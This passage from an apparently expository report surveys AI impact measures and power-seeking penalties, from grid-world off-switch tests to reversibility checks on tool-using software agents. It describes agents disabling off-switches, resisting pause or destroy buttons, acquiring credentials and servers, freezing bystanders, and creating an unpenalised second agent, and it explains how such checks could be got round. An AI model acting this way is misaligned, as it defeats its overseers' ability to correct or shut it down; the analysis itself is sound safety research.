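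Neither paper reports an off-switch test of relative reachability with both two-way scoring and the stepwise inaction baseline. Turner and colleagues expected this combination to pass in all five of their worlds. The dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* states without qualification that it would pass, but reports no new run. The expectation is reasonable because two-way relative reachability passed the off-switch test with the inaction baseline and Krakovna and colleagues' conveyor-belt test with the stepwise inaction baseline. Krakovna and colleagues couldn't run the stepwise baseline in the off-switch world because their method of calculating idle histories assumed a deterministic environment.

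### How the cruder test passes

Plain unreachability passes with both baselines, although it gives one broken vase the same score as a hundred. The inaction baseline compares the agent's state with one in which the switch has already ended the run. Once the agent has removed the switch, it presumably can't reach that state any more, so it gets the maximum score of 1. Losses-only relative reachability can register the same loss, but only as one state in an average over all states, because the agent can't reach any other state from a finished run.

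The starting-state baseline, by contrast, is a state in which the switch still exists. An agent that has removed the switch can't return to any such state, and even losses-only scoring counts this as a large loss.

Both explanations depend on the agent being unable to put the switch back. Suppose it could restore the switch and let itself be shut down in a total of three steps. Its unreachability score with the inaction baseline would then be 0.03 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 0 without discounting, the same as for the rented servers. The cruder test would probably fail too.

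The experiments support the claim that losses-only scoring ignores gains, but they provide limited evidence about irreversibility vetoes. The agent can't undo the gain they test, and a veto based on plain unreachability would have blocked it. Neither paper tests a step that is both reversible and dangerous.

The result also depends on how shutdown works. Krakovna and colleagues note that it does not hold in Safe Interruptibility, an older grid world where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the run continues.

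### What the grid worlds leave out

The agent in these worlds has no money, computing power or influence to acquire, so disabling the switch only lets it keep abilities it had from the start. Thorstad complains that Turner and colleagues, in their work on power, move from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources "without extended argument". Applying the results of these experiments to the acquisition of servers and credentials would require a similar argument.

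The opportunity to disable the switch also lapses after two steps, by design. This favors two-way scoring, which barely registers an opportunity that stays open. Letting the agent disable its switch at any time would make the test harder, and probably more realistic for many resources.

Nobody else in the world loses anything, either. The people who might want to stop the agent appear only as a rule that ends the run. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, object that both measures consider only the agent's own future abilities. Their grid world, modeled on the game Minecraft, has a factory that agents can enter only with a key, and only one key exists. An agent that takes the key away loses no options of its own but locks everyone else out.

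Their remedy is to include other agents' prospects in the reward. In one version, the agent receives an extra reward at the end of its run, in proportion to

$$\sum_{V} P(V)\,\min\left(V(s'),\,V(s_0)\right)$$

V is a possible value function for somebody else, which gives the reward they can expect from a given state, and P(V) is its probability. s₀ is the starting state and s′ is the final state. Because of the minimum, the agent gains nothing by leaving others better off than they were, but loses if it leaves them worse off. If the others could expect 10 points with the key in its place and 0 without it, an agent that kept the key would reduce the sum from 10 to 0.

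This measure also scores only losses, but it still responds to the key because it counts other people's losses. A measure that ignores gains can therefore still detect a harmful acquisition if it covers the people harmed. However, the agent needs to know roughly what those people value and how well they could achieve it. Anyone whose interests are left out would still be unprotected.

### Larger worlds and later versions

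Both measures were still limited to tiny worlds when *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, introduced a much larger test environment. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells live, die and spread by simple rules. The paper described both measures as promising but in need of further research before they could handle worlds of that size.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, by Turner and colleagues, tested attainable utility in SafeLife, which has billions of states, whereas Correction and its companion environments have dozens. The agent earned rewards for creating grey cells or removing red ones, and the researchers measured side effects by how much it disturbed green cells. Compared with the same learning algorithm without a penalty, the attainable utility agent caused 28 per cent of the side effects on one task, 39 and 63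 per cent on two others, and about 75 per cent on the fourth. It also earned 11 per cent more reward than the unpenalised algorithm on the most chaotic task.

These are good results for avoiding damage, but they don't show whether an agent would seek resources. None of the tasks has an off-switch or anything to accumulate, and an agent that became far more capable without touching a green cell would have had a perfect side-effect score.

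The same paper contains a theorem that points the other way. It resembles the one-step limit on POWER but covers longer journeys. Suppose that the agent can get from one state to another, and back again, with certainty. If k is the number of steps in the longer of the two journeys and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the most the agent could collect differs between the states by at most

$$\frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}$$

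If a step takes k moves to make and k to undo, it changes the total the agent can collect by at most 1 − γᵏ of the maximum, which is 1/(1−γ). At the SafeLife agents' discount factor of 0.97, a step that takes three moves each way therefore changes attainable utility by at most 9 per cent of the maximum. At 0.996 the limit is 1.2 per cent. Turner and colleagues consider this low limit an advantage, and it was one in SafeLife, where their agent could move crates and put them back later with little penalty, while an agent penalized for every change earned less. But the limit depends only on γ and k, so it is the same for acquiring administrator credentials as for moving a crate if both take the same number of moves to do and undo.

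More recently, Nayebi (2025) changed the measure itself. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* adapts the attainable utility penalty to an agent that can't observe everything and must act on its beliefs. The setting is again an off-switch, but in a one-round game where the agent can act at once, wait for a human's decision or shut itself down. Nayebi's penalty is based on features of the state the agent expects to be in next, rather than on what it could collect later. One of those features can be whether the off-switch works. Disabling the switch then changes that feature from 1 to 0 immediately, whether or not the agent could have disabled it a step later.

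Nayebi proves that an agent whose objective has suitable weights waits for the human and keeps the switch working. This is mainly secured by separate terms for deferring to the human and preserving the switch, which are weighted more heavily than the impact penalty. The designer has therefore specified the switch in advance. This is a sensible way to protect a switch, but it gives no evidence that a general penalty would cover a resource the designer hadn't specified.

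*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) applied a related penalty to language-model agents, but its two main tests measure planted software vulnerabilities and ethical violations in text games, not acquired resources. No published experiment with either original measure seems to let an agent accumulate money, compute or influence. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) may already provide a suitable setting for such an experiment. Its simulated language-model agents must keep finding electrical power to survive, and they can draw up to 5 units at a time from a shared battery or take 10 from a forbidden grid that never runs out.

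## Attempts to penalise power directly

An agent can gain dangerous abilities that it could give up at any time, and gaining them may hardly change its attainable utility. Several researchers have therefore tried to measure and penalize power itself. Their earlier measures are based on the agent, and some later ones on the people around it.

### Penalizing control

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, suggested penalizing an agent's influence over its surroundings as well as its side effects. For example, they would want a cleaning robot to keep its water bucket out of a room of delicate electronic equipment, even if it had no plans to clean there, because it could so easily do damage. An irreversibility veto would let the robot in, since it could carry the bucket out again.

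The measure they considered is empowerment, which expresses an agent's control over its future in bits:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p}\; I(A;\, S_T \mid s)$$

A is a sequence of T actions and S_T is the state that follows them. I is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing the actions provides about the resulting state. The maximum is over every probability distribution p from which the agent might draw its actions. If nothing happens by chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent could be in after T steps. An agent locked in a small room has little empowerment, but more if it holds the key.

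Researchers usually reward agents for empowerment. Amodei and colleagues proposed penalising it instead, but acknowledged that this would not quite work as written, because empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls the world, not how much the agent affects it. A button that cuts off electricity to a million houses adds only one bit of empowerment, since the agent can either press it or not. Permission to type a twenty-letter note adds about 94 bits. If somebody writes down everything the agent does, the agent has maximum empowerment, even if the notes are immediately thrown away.

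They also noticed a perverse incentive. An agent penalized for its options can reduce the penalty by destroying them, for example by smashing a vase so that it no longer has the option of smashing it later. The six-state world, where an agent can take administrator credentials or delete the only customer database, has the same problem:

| Where the agent is | Empowerment over one move | Over two moves |
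|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permissions | 2 bits | 2.58 bits |
| Administrator credentials | 2.32 bits | 2.58 bits |
| Database deleted | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Deleting the database removes all the agent's empowerment, so a penalty on empowerment favors the deletion. Taking the credentials adds a third of a bit of empowerment when calculated one move ahead and nothing when calculated two moves ahead, because within two moves the agent could have taken them anyway. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* objects more generally that empowerment is "discontinuously sensitive to the arbitrary choice of horizon".

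A penalty on the change in empowerment, in either direction, would at least stop favoring the deletion. But it still wouldn't penalize an equal swap of one option for another, as in Krakovna and colleagues' example of the sushi and the vase. Suppose an agent gives up a choice of sixteen desktop wallpapers and receives a choice of sixteen settings for a hospital's power supply. Each choice contributes four bits of empowerment, so the penalty is zero.

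### Staying switched on as a proxy for power

In 2020, Turner considered a simpler proxy for power in general. He used attainable utility with two-way scoring and a single auxiliary reward function, which equals 1 whenever the agent is switched on. His earlier work with colleagues had used the same function in its shutdown calculation.

There is a good case for this proxy, since money, computing power and access all help an agent to keep running, and an agent that had taken over the world would be very hard to switch off. Turner thought the proxy would correctly penalise both gaining these resources and taking over. He thought it would cover every classic scenario of AI catastrophe if the comparison came after a week of waiting instead of immediately. A large part of the appeal for Turner was that the designer wouldn't have to tell the agent anything about human values.

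Turner objects to his own proposal. Agents gain power to achieve their goals better, and a very capable agent searching for the best plan with a low penalty may find one that greatly improves its prospects without improving its measured chance of survival. In his example, the agent builds a machine that watches its behavior. If the agent starts trying to maximize its survival, the machine steps in and limits the agent's chance of survival to what it was before. The agent can then gain as much power as it likes for its real goal without changing the proxy.

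The proxy can fail without any such trick if the agent is already fairly safe from shutdown. Suppose it has a one in 10,000 chance of being switched off at each step, and the discount factor is 0.996. It can then expect about 244 points for staying on, compared with 250 if it could never be switched off. Control of every computer in the country could therefore raise the proxy by at most 2.5 per cent.

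### Penalizing improvement at the agent's own goal

Turner's answer was to drop the proxy and use the agent's task reward, R, as the auxiliary reward function. The penalty becomes

$$\lambda\,\frac{\left|\,Q_R(s,a) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)\,\right|}{Q_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

A penalty that measures the agent's ability to survive can miss gains in its ability to achieve its own goal, R, but a penalty that measures its ability to achieve R can't. One might object that the agent really maximizes R minus the penalty. Turner replied that this total can never exceed R alone, because the penalty only subtracts. Limiting what the agent could achieve under R therefore also limits what it could achieve under the reward it really pursues.

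He then made three changes. Q includes the reward the agent collects immediately, so the formula penalizes it for simply doing its job. Turner removed the immediate reward and compared only the agent's prospects afterward. Let s_a be the next state if the agent takes action a, s_∅ the next state if it does nothing, and V_R the most it could collect under R from a given state. The change in its prospects is

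$$\Delta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[V_R(s_a)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[V_R(s_\varnothing)\right]$$

The agent can now collect as much reward as it likes in a single step, provided its prospects don't improve. As Evan Hubinger pointed out, this is safe only if the agent can safely take whatever reward it can get in one step.

In the second change, Turner replaced the denominator Q_R(s,∅) with V_R(s) − Q_R(s,∅), because Q_R(s,∅) grows as the agent becomes more powerful, which shrinks the penalty when it matters most. He also suspected that the last small improvements are the dangerous ones. An agent might get from 50 to 90 per cent of the best possible result by being more useful to its designers, but getting from 90 to 99 per cent would probably mean taking power away from people. The new denominator is the most reward the agent could collect from now on minus the most it could collect if it did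 nothing this step, which is the reward it loses by idling for one step. If the denominator is zero, doing nothing is already optimal, and the agent does nothing.

Finally, he stopped counting decreases. Many cautious plans reduce what the agent could achieve under R, and he saw no reason to discourage them. The result is

$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\left(\Delta(s,a),\,0\right)}{V_R(s) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

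The new denominator fixes the weakness that attainable utility has when an opportunity stays open. Suppose an agent's best move is to rent servers, which earns nothing immediately, and it could also rent them one step later. If its prospects after renting are v, its prospects after waiting are γv, because everything happens one step later, so Δ is (1−γ)v. The denominator is the value lost by idling for a step, γ(1−γ)v, so the ratio is 1/γ. At a discount factor of 0.996, the penalty is about 1.004λ, compared with 0.004λ under Turner's first own-goal formula.

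### What the own-goal penalty does in practice

Turner tried the final formula in Correction, the grid world with the off-switch. The model-free agent disabled the switch only at penalty weights (λ) up to 0.125, compared with up to 1 under the original penalty. It therefore left the switch alone at the default weight of 0.67.

This is an improvement, but the formula suggests that it does not come from measuring how much power the agent gains. In the calculation for the servers, v cancelled out, so the result is the same however much the agent gains. An ordinary step toward a goal gives the same result, because it also leaves the agent one step ahead of where waiting would have left it. Disabling the switch at the last moment gives 1/γ again, because the whole loss from shutdown appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Each step of the agent's best plan therefore incurs a penalty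 of about λ, except the last, which ends the run.

Reaching a goal nine steps away incurs eight penalties, which at λ = 0.125 add up to the 1 point that the goal is worth. If the route in Correction is about that long, an agent with λ above 0.125 would also refuse to walk nine steps to a goal with no off-switch in the way. In that case, it leaves the switch alone only because the penalties for the trip exceed the value of the goal.

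The formula doesn't necessarily favor a modest plan over a powerful one, either. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for finishing a job. It can do the job in 20 ordinary steps, or spend one step renting servers that do the whole job in five more, however much the agent has already done. If it rents, the first five steps are penalized and the sixth, which finishes the job, is not. If it works without the servers, the first 14 steps are not penalized, because renting would still finish the job at least as soon as continuing, so the agent is no closer to finishing than if it had waited. The next five steps are penalized, and the last is not. Both plans incur five penalties, but renting brings the reward sooner, so an agent that does the job at all will rent.

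Turner hoped that the formula would penalize catastrophic plans at least ten times as heavily as any reasonable plan. A designer could then start with a high λ and lower it until the agent did something useful, well before it did anything terrible. He left open whether the formula encourages mild behavior in richer worlds. In the server example, it penalizes the two plans equally.

His last change also makes the formula count gains and ignore losses, the opposite of losses-only scoring. An agent can then return credentials without a penalty, which losses-only scoring discourages. But it can also delete a database without a penalty if the deletion doesn't help with its task. To guard against both power-seeking and irreversible damage, a designer would have to add a separate check for the damage.

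Turner has since added a disclaimer to the top of the proposal, saying that he had treated reward functions as specifying an agent's goals and now considers this a misconception that can seriously damage people's understanding of AI. He now sees reward as a signal that shapes a system during training, and the trained system need not pursue it. This removes the main attraction of the own-goal penalty, because if an agent trained on R ends up caring about something else, it can become much better at that without becoming better at R, and R is then only another proxy.

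### Power held by a second agent

The researcher Stuart Armstrong raised an objection that applies to every measure discussed so far. Attainable utility measures what one agent could achieve. If that agent creates a second one with the same task but no penalty, the formula doesn't include the second agent's abilities. The second agent can therefore become very powerful while the first agent's penalty stays close to zero.

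The definition permits this because its value functions refer to the first agent's own future actions. Credentials held by someone else count only if they change what the first agent could do. The gap is especially wide under the stepwise inaction baseline. Once the first agent stops acting, its behavior matches the baseline, so it receives no further penalty, whatever the second agent does.

Armstrong compared several penalties under the inaction baseline, which uses the history in which the agent never acted. Under this baseline, a second agent mostly neutralizes a penalty on having too much power, such as attainable utility, but not a penalty on having too little, such as relative reachability. An agent can hide extra power by letting another agent hold it, but it can't hide a loss that way. If the only copy of a database is gone, the first agent can't reach the states that contained it,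 no matter who deleted it. Armstrong concluded that a second agent neutralizes both kinds of penalty under the stepwise inaction baseline.

Measures that react to resource gains are easier to escape than those that ignore them, which is a problem for attempts to penalise power. Turner's own-goal penalty is even easier to escape because it ignores decreases, so the first agent could lose every ability it had without incurring a penalty.

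Turner thought at first that using the agent's own goal, R, in the penalty would remove the motive to create a second agent, because the second agent would have to limit the first agent's ability to pursue R to keep the penalty at zero. Armstrong answered that the problem is more general. V_R assumes that the agent can follow its best plan, so an agent that can restrict its own future actions can change what V_R measures. Creating a second agent is a particularly clear way of doing this.

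Turner largely agreed, and wondered whether some design would give the agent no incentive to do it. He called the gap between an agent's measured power and its actual power probably the main open problem for impact measures, but thought it could be solved. Critics had declared the approach dead several times before, and each time the problem had turned out to be a design choice he could change. He would therefore be surprised if this one were insurmountable, though he conceded that it had survived all his other improvements, which was some evidence that it was harder.

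That attitude is reasonable for a research program, but it doesn't answer Armstrong. Turner was not especially hopeful that impact measures would restrain advanced AI. He expected competition to tempt companies to cut corners on a safety measure that made their systems slower or more cautious, and the first company to set the penalty's weight too low could undo everyone else's care. He valued the research mainly because it helped people think more clearly about power.

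### Measuring what one person can do

A measure of other people's options avoids part of Armstrong's objection. If a person can no longer open a door, the measure falls regardless of which agent has the key. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues take this approach by reducing an agent's reward when it leaves others worse off, but the agent needs to know roughly what those people value. Another line of research tries to do without that knowledge.

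Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment. The assistant's reward is

$$R(s_a, s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_a, s_h) + c \cdot \mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h)$$

Here, s_a and s_h are the states of the assistant and the human, R_original covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight on the human's empowerment. In their grid world, heavy blocks trap a simulated person, and the assistant can move the blocks but can't see where the person wants to go. The researchers estimated empowerment by simulating 1,000 random futures and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes.

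In each of 100 trials, the person started in the center of the grid with blocks on all four sides. The person reached the goal every time with the empowering assistant. With an assistant that tried to infer the goal, the person also always succeeded if there were only two candidate goals and the true one was among them. If every space was a candidate, the success rate fell to 50 per cent, because the assistant sometimes put a block on top of the true goal. The empowering assistant was slower, averaging 4.8 steps against 2.57 for the best case of goal inference.

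The method requires knowing where the person is and which moves they could make, but not their goals or how they choose their moves. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which develops the same approach, warns that a person's actions may be hard to observe in practice. It also notes that empowerment can conflict with what a person wants, since pursuing one goal often means giving up others, and that anyone could reverse the objective's sign and train an agent to disempower people.

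Whether the assistant is penalised for gaining resources depends on whose options it counts. If it takes the only key from the person it is helping, that person's empowerment falls and so does the assistant's reward. Its reward doesn't change if it takes the key from a stranger, or if it acquires a thousand servers without affecting the person it is helping.

### Bystanders

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested what happens to the stranger. They generated 400 small grid worlds containing a user, a bystander and an assistant, and trained the assistant either to empower the user or to infer and serve the user's goal. Afterward they measured the bystander's empowerment and compared it with the level under an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of worlds in which the trained assistant left the bystander with less:

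| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant's training included no reference to the bystander, so it had no reason to harm them. In one world, the assistant pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. When it could freeze people, the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander whenever they tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The empowering assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander, because its estimates were already based on the bystander moving at random.

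Many of these harms were reversible. The assistant could have stepped off the goal at any moment, and a freeze lasted only three steps. A check on whether the assistant could undo its own actions would have allowed them.

The comparison with a random assistant probably makes some of the percentages look worse than they are. In one world, the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant left the box where it was. A random assistant would sometimes move the box by accident, so leaving it alone counts as disempowerment, even though failing to help someone is less troubling than freezing them.

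Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 worlds where the original objective had disempowered the bystander, this joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward. The joint objective also requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander could take, which is hard with one bystander and may be unrealistic with many.

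### Long-term human power

If an objective sums empowerment across people, a large gain for one person can outweigh another person losing all of theirs. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed an objective that limits such trade-offs. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, revised it and derived most of its form from explicit axioms.

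Their calculation starts with C, the discounted probability that a person would attain a given goal. For reachability, the agent is assumed to try its best. C instead depends on how people with that goal would actually behave, including their mistakes, and on what the AI system would do. It therefore doesn't credit anyone with a brilliant plan that they would never find. A person's power is

$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h(g)^{\zeta}$$

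The sum runs over every goal g that the person might have. The exponent ζ is above 1 so that reliable options count for more, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Someone who can choose with certainty between four outcomes has 2 bits of power. If each attempt succeeds only half the time, the sum with ζ = 2 is 4 × ¼ = 1, and the person has 0 bits.

The next formula combines everybody's power:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

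A person with little power adds a large term to the sum, and one with a great deal adds almost nothing. Suppose two administrators, Ana and Ben, can each choose reliably between four settings, and ξ is 1. The results for some possible gains by an AI agent, ignoring delay, are:

| What the agent does | Ana's power | Ben's power | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1 |
| Acquires servers that nobody else needed | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1 |
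| Takes Ana's only key and leaves her one option | 0 bits | 2 bits | −0.32 |
| Does the same and gives Ben 1,000 options | 0 bits | About 10 bits | Just below 0 |
| Takes Ana's key but opens the door whenever she asks | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1 |

The measure changes sharply when the agent takes the key, even though the agent could return it at once. A full version of the objective adds up results over time, so a short loan lowers the total less than a permanent theft does. No benefit to Ben can make up for Ana's loss.

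With ξ at 1, that protection stops one other person's gains from compensating for the loss of someone's last choice between two options, but the gains of two others can still do so. The 2026 paper proves that the protection holds against k others, each starting with 1 bit, if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. To protect one person's last choice against the interests of a thousand others, ξ would have to be about 10, or about 20 for a million. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this much aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it as a kind of minimal individual right.

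The objective doesn't penalize the agent's own power. One result is what Heitzig and Potham call "inadvertent power seeking". An agent that does research and shares what it finds may gain more power than the people it tells, because only the agent can understand some of the findings. In 2026 they added that it is debatable whether this is a problem if people's power grows too. That seems fair for the servers, as long as the agent behaves as predicted. The last row of the table is more worrying. Ana has lost control of the door, but her score hasn't changed because C is calculated on the assumption that the agent cooperates.

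The objective can also give an agent a reason to protect itself. In a small model with a pause button and a destroy button, Heitzig and Potham found that the agent will usually disable the destroy button, because pressing it would permanently deprive people of the agent's help. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects people to use the buttons too often or its help adds too much to their power, so a more useful agent is more likely to resist being paused. Heitzig and Potham also expect that the agent might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped those people reach their goals.

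Like Du and colleagues' assistant, the agent doesn't have to know what anyone wants, but it needs a list of possible goals, a model of how people would pursue each one, and a good model of the world. The 2025 version also requires estimates of people's habits, their rationality and their expectations of one another. Somebody must also decide who counts as a person. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a convenient but wrong model, leading to wishful thinking about how much power people have.

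The evidence so far is slight. In the 2025 experiment, a robot shared a small grid world with one simulated person behind a locked door. The robot did not know where the person wanted to go, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Nobody in that world stood to lose anything from the robot's gains. The 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves testing to a companion paper.

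One suggestion in both papers comes closer to penalizing a reversible gain. To discourage dependence on the system, a designer could make it assume a small chance that it will malfunction and act at random, or even try to minimize human power. The agent's score would then depend on what it could do with its resources, as well as what it plans to do. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of the worst kind of malfunction, and that administrator credentials would let the agent reduce Ana and Ben to one option each. With the other parameters set to 1 and only a single period, accepting the credentials lowers the long-term score from 1 to 0.957, even if the agent never intends to use them. The same assumption would count against taking Ana's key. The size of the reduction depends on the probability the designer chooses and on whether the agent's world model includes the harm it could do.

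Heitzig and Potham also mention using their measure as a constraint, so that an agent with some other task could never let long-term human power fall below where it started. This would be a veto on people's losses instead of the agent's own. They warn that it might leave the agent with no permissible action, because human power can fall for reasons the agent can't prevent.

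## Reversibility checks on present-day software agents

Nobody can list every state of a company's computer systems, so a veto based on the reachability formula is impractical there. Developers who want to restrain software agents usually focus instead on the agents' tools, which are operations the agent can call, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Many agents find and call their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Someone can review the tools in advance and record which effects the agent could reverse.

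These written judgements replace the formula and can cover things it ignores. Whether such a check stops a step that gains resources therefore depends largely on what its designers wrote about that kind of step.

### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five Reversibility Classes:

| Class | What puts a call in this class | Suggested policy |
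|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited, known cost | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; also changes to access, credentials, availability or physical state | Ask each time |
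| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, destruction beyond recovery, or anything else that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act alone |

By default, the software asks a person to approve any call rated R2 or higher. It adds no restriction to R0 and R1 calls, which remain subject to the agent's existing permissions. It rates any call it doesn't recognize as R4.

R1 requires exact restoration, which has three conditions. A full record of the earlier state must exist. The agent must already have the authority to write that state back without help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

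An agent that gives itself administrator rights on an internal system could meet all three conditions. The system keeps the old list of permissions, the agent can restore it, and nobody outside the company notices. These conditions alone would make the step R1, and the agent could go ahead. The step belongs in R3 only because the definition of R3 names access and credentials. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that R3 combines recovery that needs a human with a categorical rule about access and availability. The categorical rule stops the agent here, and it applies however easily the agent could give the rights back.

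Because an action's class depends partly on the agent's authority, gaining power can reduce the number of later actions that need approval. Changing a setting that only an administrator can change back is R3 for an agent with ordinary permissions, but could be R1 for one with administrator credentials. The lower class isn't automatic, since somebody has to record a reason for it. A saved copy of a file also can't justify a lower class for payments, access changes or disclosures.

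### Servers, keys and budgets

Waghmare and Sufi's registry covers 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents. It has 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. About two-thirds would therefore run without a request for approval. The paper doesn't rate tools that create computing servers, keys or accounts, but its criteria are enough to rate most of them.

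New keys, accounts and permissions change credentials or access, so they belong in R3 and need approval each time. Rented servers can't be R1, because the provider has received the order. They are R2 if the agent can cancel for a known fee, and the agent then has to ask unless the rental fits within a budget approved in advance. The budget limits what the agent spends but not what it can do with the servers. At 5 dollars per server per day, a 100-dollar budget rents twenty servers for a day, which the agent could use to translate documents or to attack a hospital's network.

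If the company owns the machines, the agent may not have to ask. Starting more servers on an internal cluster could be R1, whether the agent starts twenty or two hundred, provided that it can shut them down again and nobody classes this as a change in availability.

If the operator trusts the source, the software can rate an unrated tool using hints from its MCP server about whether the tool only reads, whether it is destructive and whether it interacts with the outside world. A tool that changes something but is neither destructive nor connected to the outside world gets R1. Creating an administrator account destroys nothing, so the tool's maker could honestly describe it as non-destructive. The fallback would let the agent create the account without asking, although R3 covers this kind of change.

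Waghmare and Sufi compared hints and registry ratings for 481 tools and found that the two gave different classes for 118. For 20 of these, including four R3 tools, the hints would have let a call through where the registry required approval.

The registry's ratings are drafts written with the help of AI. Sufi reviewed 150 of them, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches, and gave 148 ratings. Only 75 matched the registry, while 67 were higher. The review included all 31 tools in R1, the only class in which an agent may change something without asking. Sufi left one there and moved the other 30 to classes that need approval. Because Sufi co-wrote the paper and could see the AI's suggestions while reviewing, neither Sufi nor the other author treats the result as a measure of accuracy. But it suggests that very few changes count as exactly restorable once a reviewer takes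 outside observers and shared systems seriously.

Waghmare and Sufi don't claim that their classes measure danger. They write that an action can cause serious harm even if someone can compensate for it afterward, and that reversibility doesn't replace severity, authorization, or field-specific limits. Using the classes as a complete safety policy would ignore this advice.

### Searching for a way back

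*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a program that searches for a way to undo each tool call before the agent makes it. A person first writes a catalogue of how the tools relate to one another, such as whether one exactly reverses another or compensates for it with some loss. At every turn, the program rebuilds its record of the current state from the database and the agent's earlier calls.

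When the agent proposes one or more calls that would change something, the program works backward from the last of them. For each call it looks up an undoing step and checks whether any conditions on that step hold in the current state. If it finds a complete inverse sequence, it scores each step u in that sequence. A step that reverses a call exactly scores w, the catalogue author's confidence in the entry, which is at most 1. A step that only compensates scores

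$$\varphi(u) = w\,(1 - w_{\text{loss}})$$

where the loss weight is a number below 1 for the kind of loss involved, such as a cancellation fee. A call that uses something up for good or has an effect outside the system scores 0. The score of the whole sequence is the score of its weakest step. The program vetoes the agent's proposal if this score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence.

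Suppose that w is 0.95 throughout. An agent buys refundable computing time, and the catalogue lists the refund fee with a loss weight of 0.1. The purchase scores 0.855 and passes. With a loss weight of 0.2, it would score 0.76 and the program would veto it. A permission that the agent can revoke scores 0.95, so it passes by a wider margin. The score is the same whether the permission opens one shared folder or the whole company's payroll.

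If the agent does both, the score is 0.855, the lower of the two. If it makes the same purchase twenty times, the score is still 0.855, because the overall score is that of the lowest-scoring step and doesn't add up losses or gains across steps.

The result also depends on which tools the agent has. If it can sign contracts but not cancel them, the search finds no inverse and the program vetoes the signing. If the agent also has a tool for cancelling contracts, the program lets it sign any number of them. Adding an undo tool can therefore remove the only restriction on a step that gains resources.

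A catalogue author could prevent this by listing administrator rights as an effect outside the system, with a score of 0. As with R3, the author would be deciding which resources are dangerous. Kang and colleagues say their score measures recoverability according to the catalogue, not overall safety or what the user has authorized.

Kang and colleagues tested the veto with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. It raised the average task reward in eight of the eighteen combinations of model and company, with the clearest gains for weaker models on the airline tasks. The veto often lowered the rewards of stronger models. Qwen3.5-27B scored lower in all three settings, and its reward in the shop fell from 0.38 to 0.17. Kang and colleagues point out that task reward does not directly measure prevented harm. Still, capable agents are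 the ones whose access most needs watching, and an operator has less reason to keep a veto that halves such an agent's task reward.

### The same steps under three checks

A simpler rule is for the agent to ask the user only before a tool call that cannot be undone. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, train small language models to follow this rule. In their simulated office and shop, every tool has one of four labels: pure calculation, read, write or destructive. A write makes a change that the agent can correct later, and the agent only has to read the current state first. A destructive call deletes data, reaches other people or moves money, and the user has to confirm it.

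None of the three papers reports a test of a resource-gaining step as such. Applying their published criteria to four examples gives these results:

| Step | Waghmare and Sufi | Kang and colleagues | Kovalenko and Redchych |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent servers, with a cancellation fee | Ask, unless within a budget | Pass if the fee has a low enough weight | Ask, because money moves |
| Add administrator rights to the agent's own account | Ask | Pass if the catalogue lists revoking as the inverse | Pass as a correctable write |
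| Read an access token in a file | Pass | Pass, because nothing changes | Pass |
| Delete the only copy of a database | Ask | Veto | Ask |

All three checks catch the deletion, but only the one that explicitly mentions access stops the agent from taking the administrator rights. In the shop, placing an order and refunding it both count as destructive, so a user would have to confirm both the purchase and its return.

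### Steps that change nothing

Reading a file changes no stored records, so there is nothing to undo. Under the Reversibility Classes, the PocketOS agent's step of reading the file that contained the access token would have been R0. The deletion would have been R4, so the software would have asked someone before the agent destroyed anything. That check would have protected the database, but it would not protect people's privacy if an agent only read their medical or salary records.

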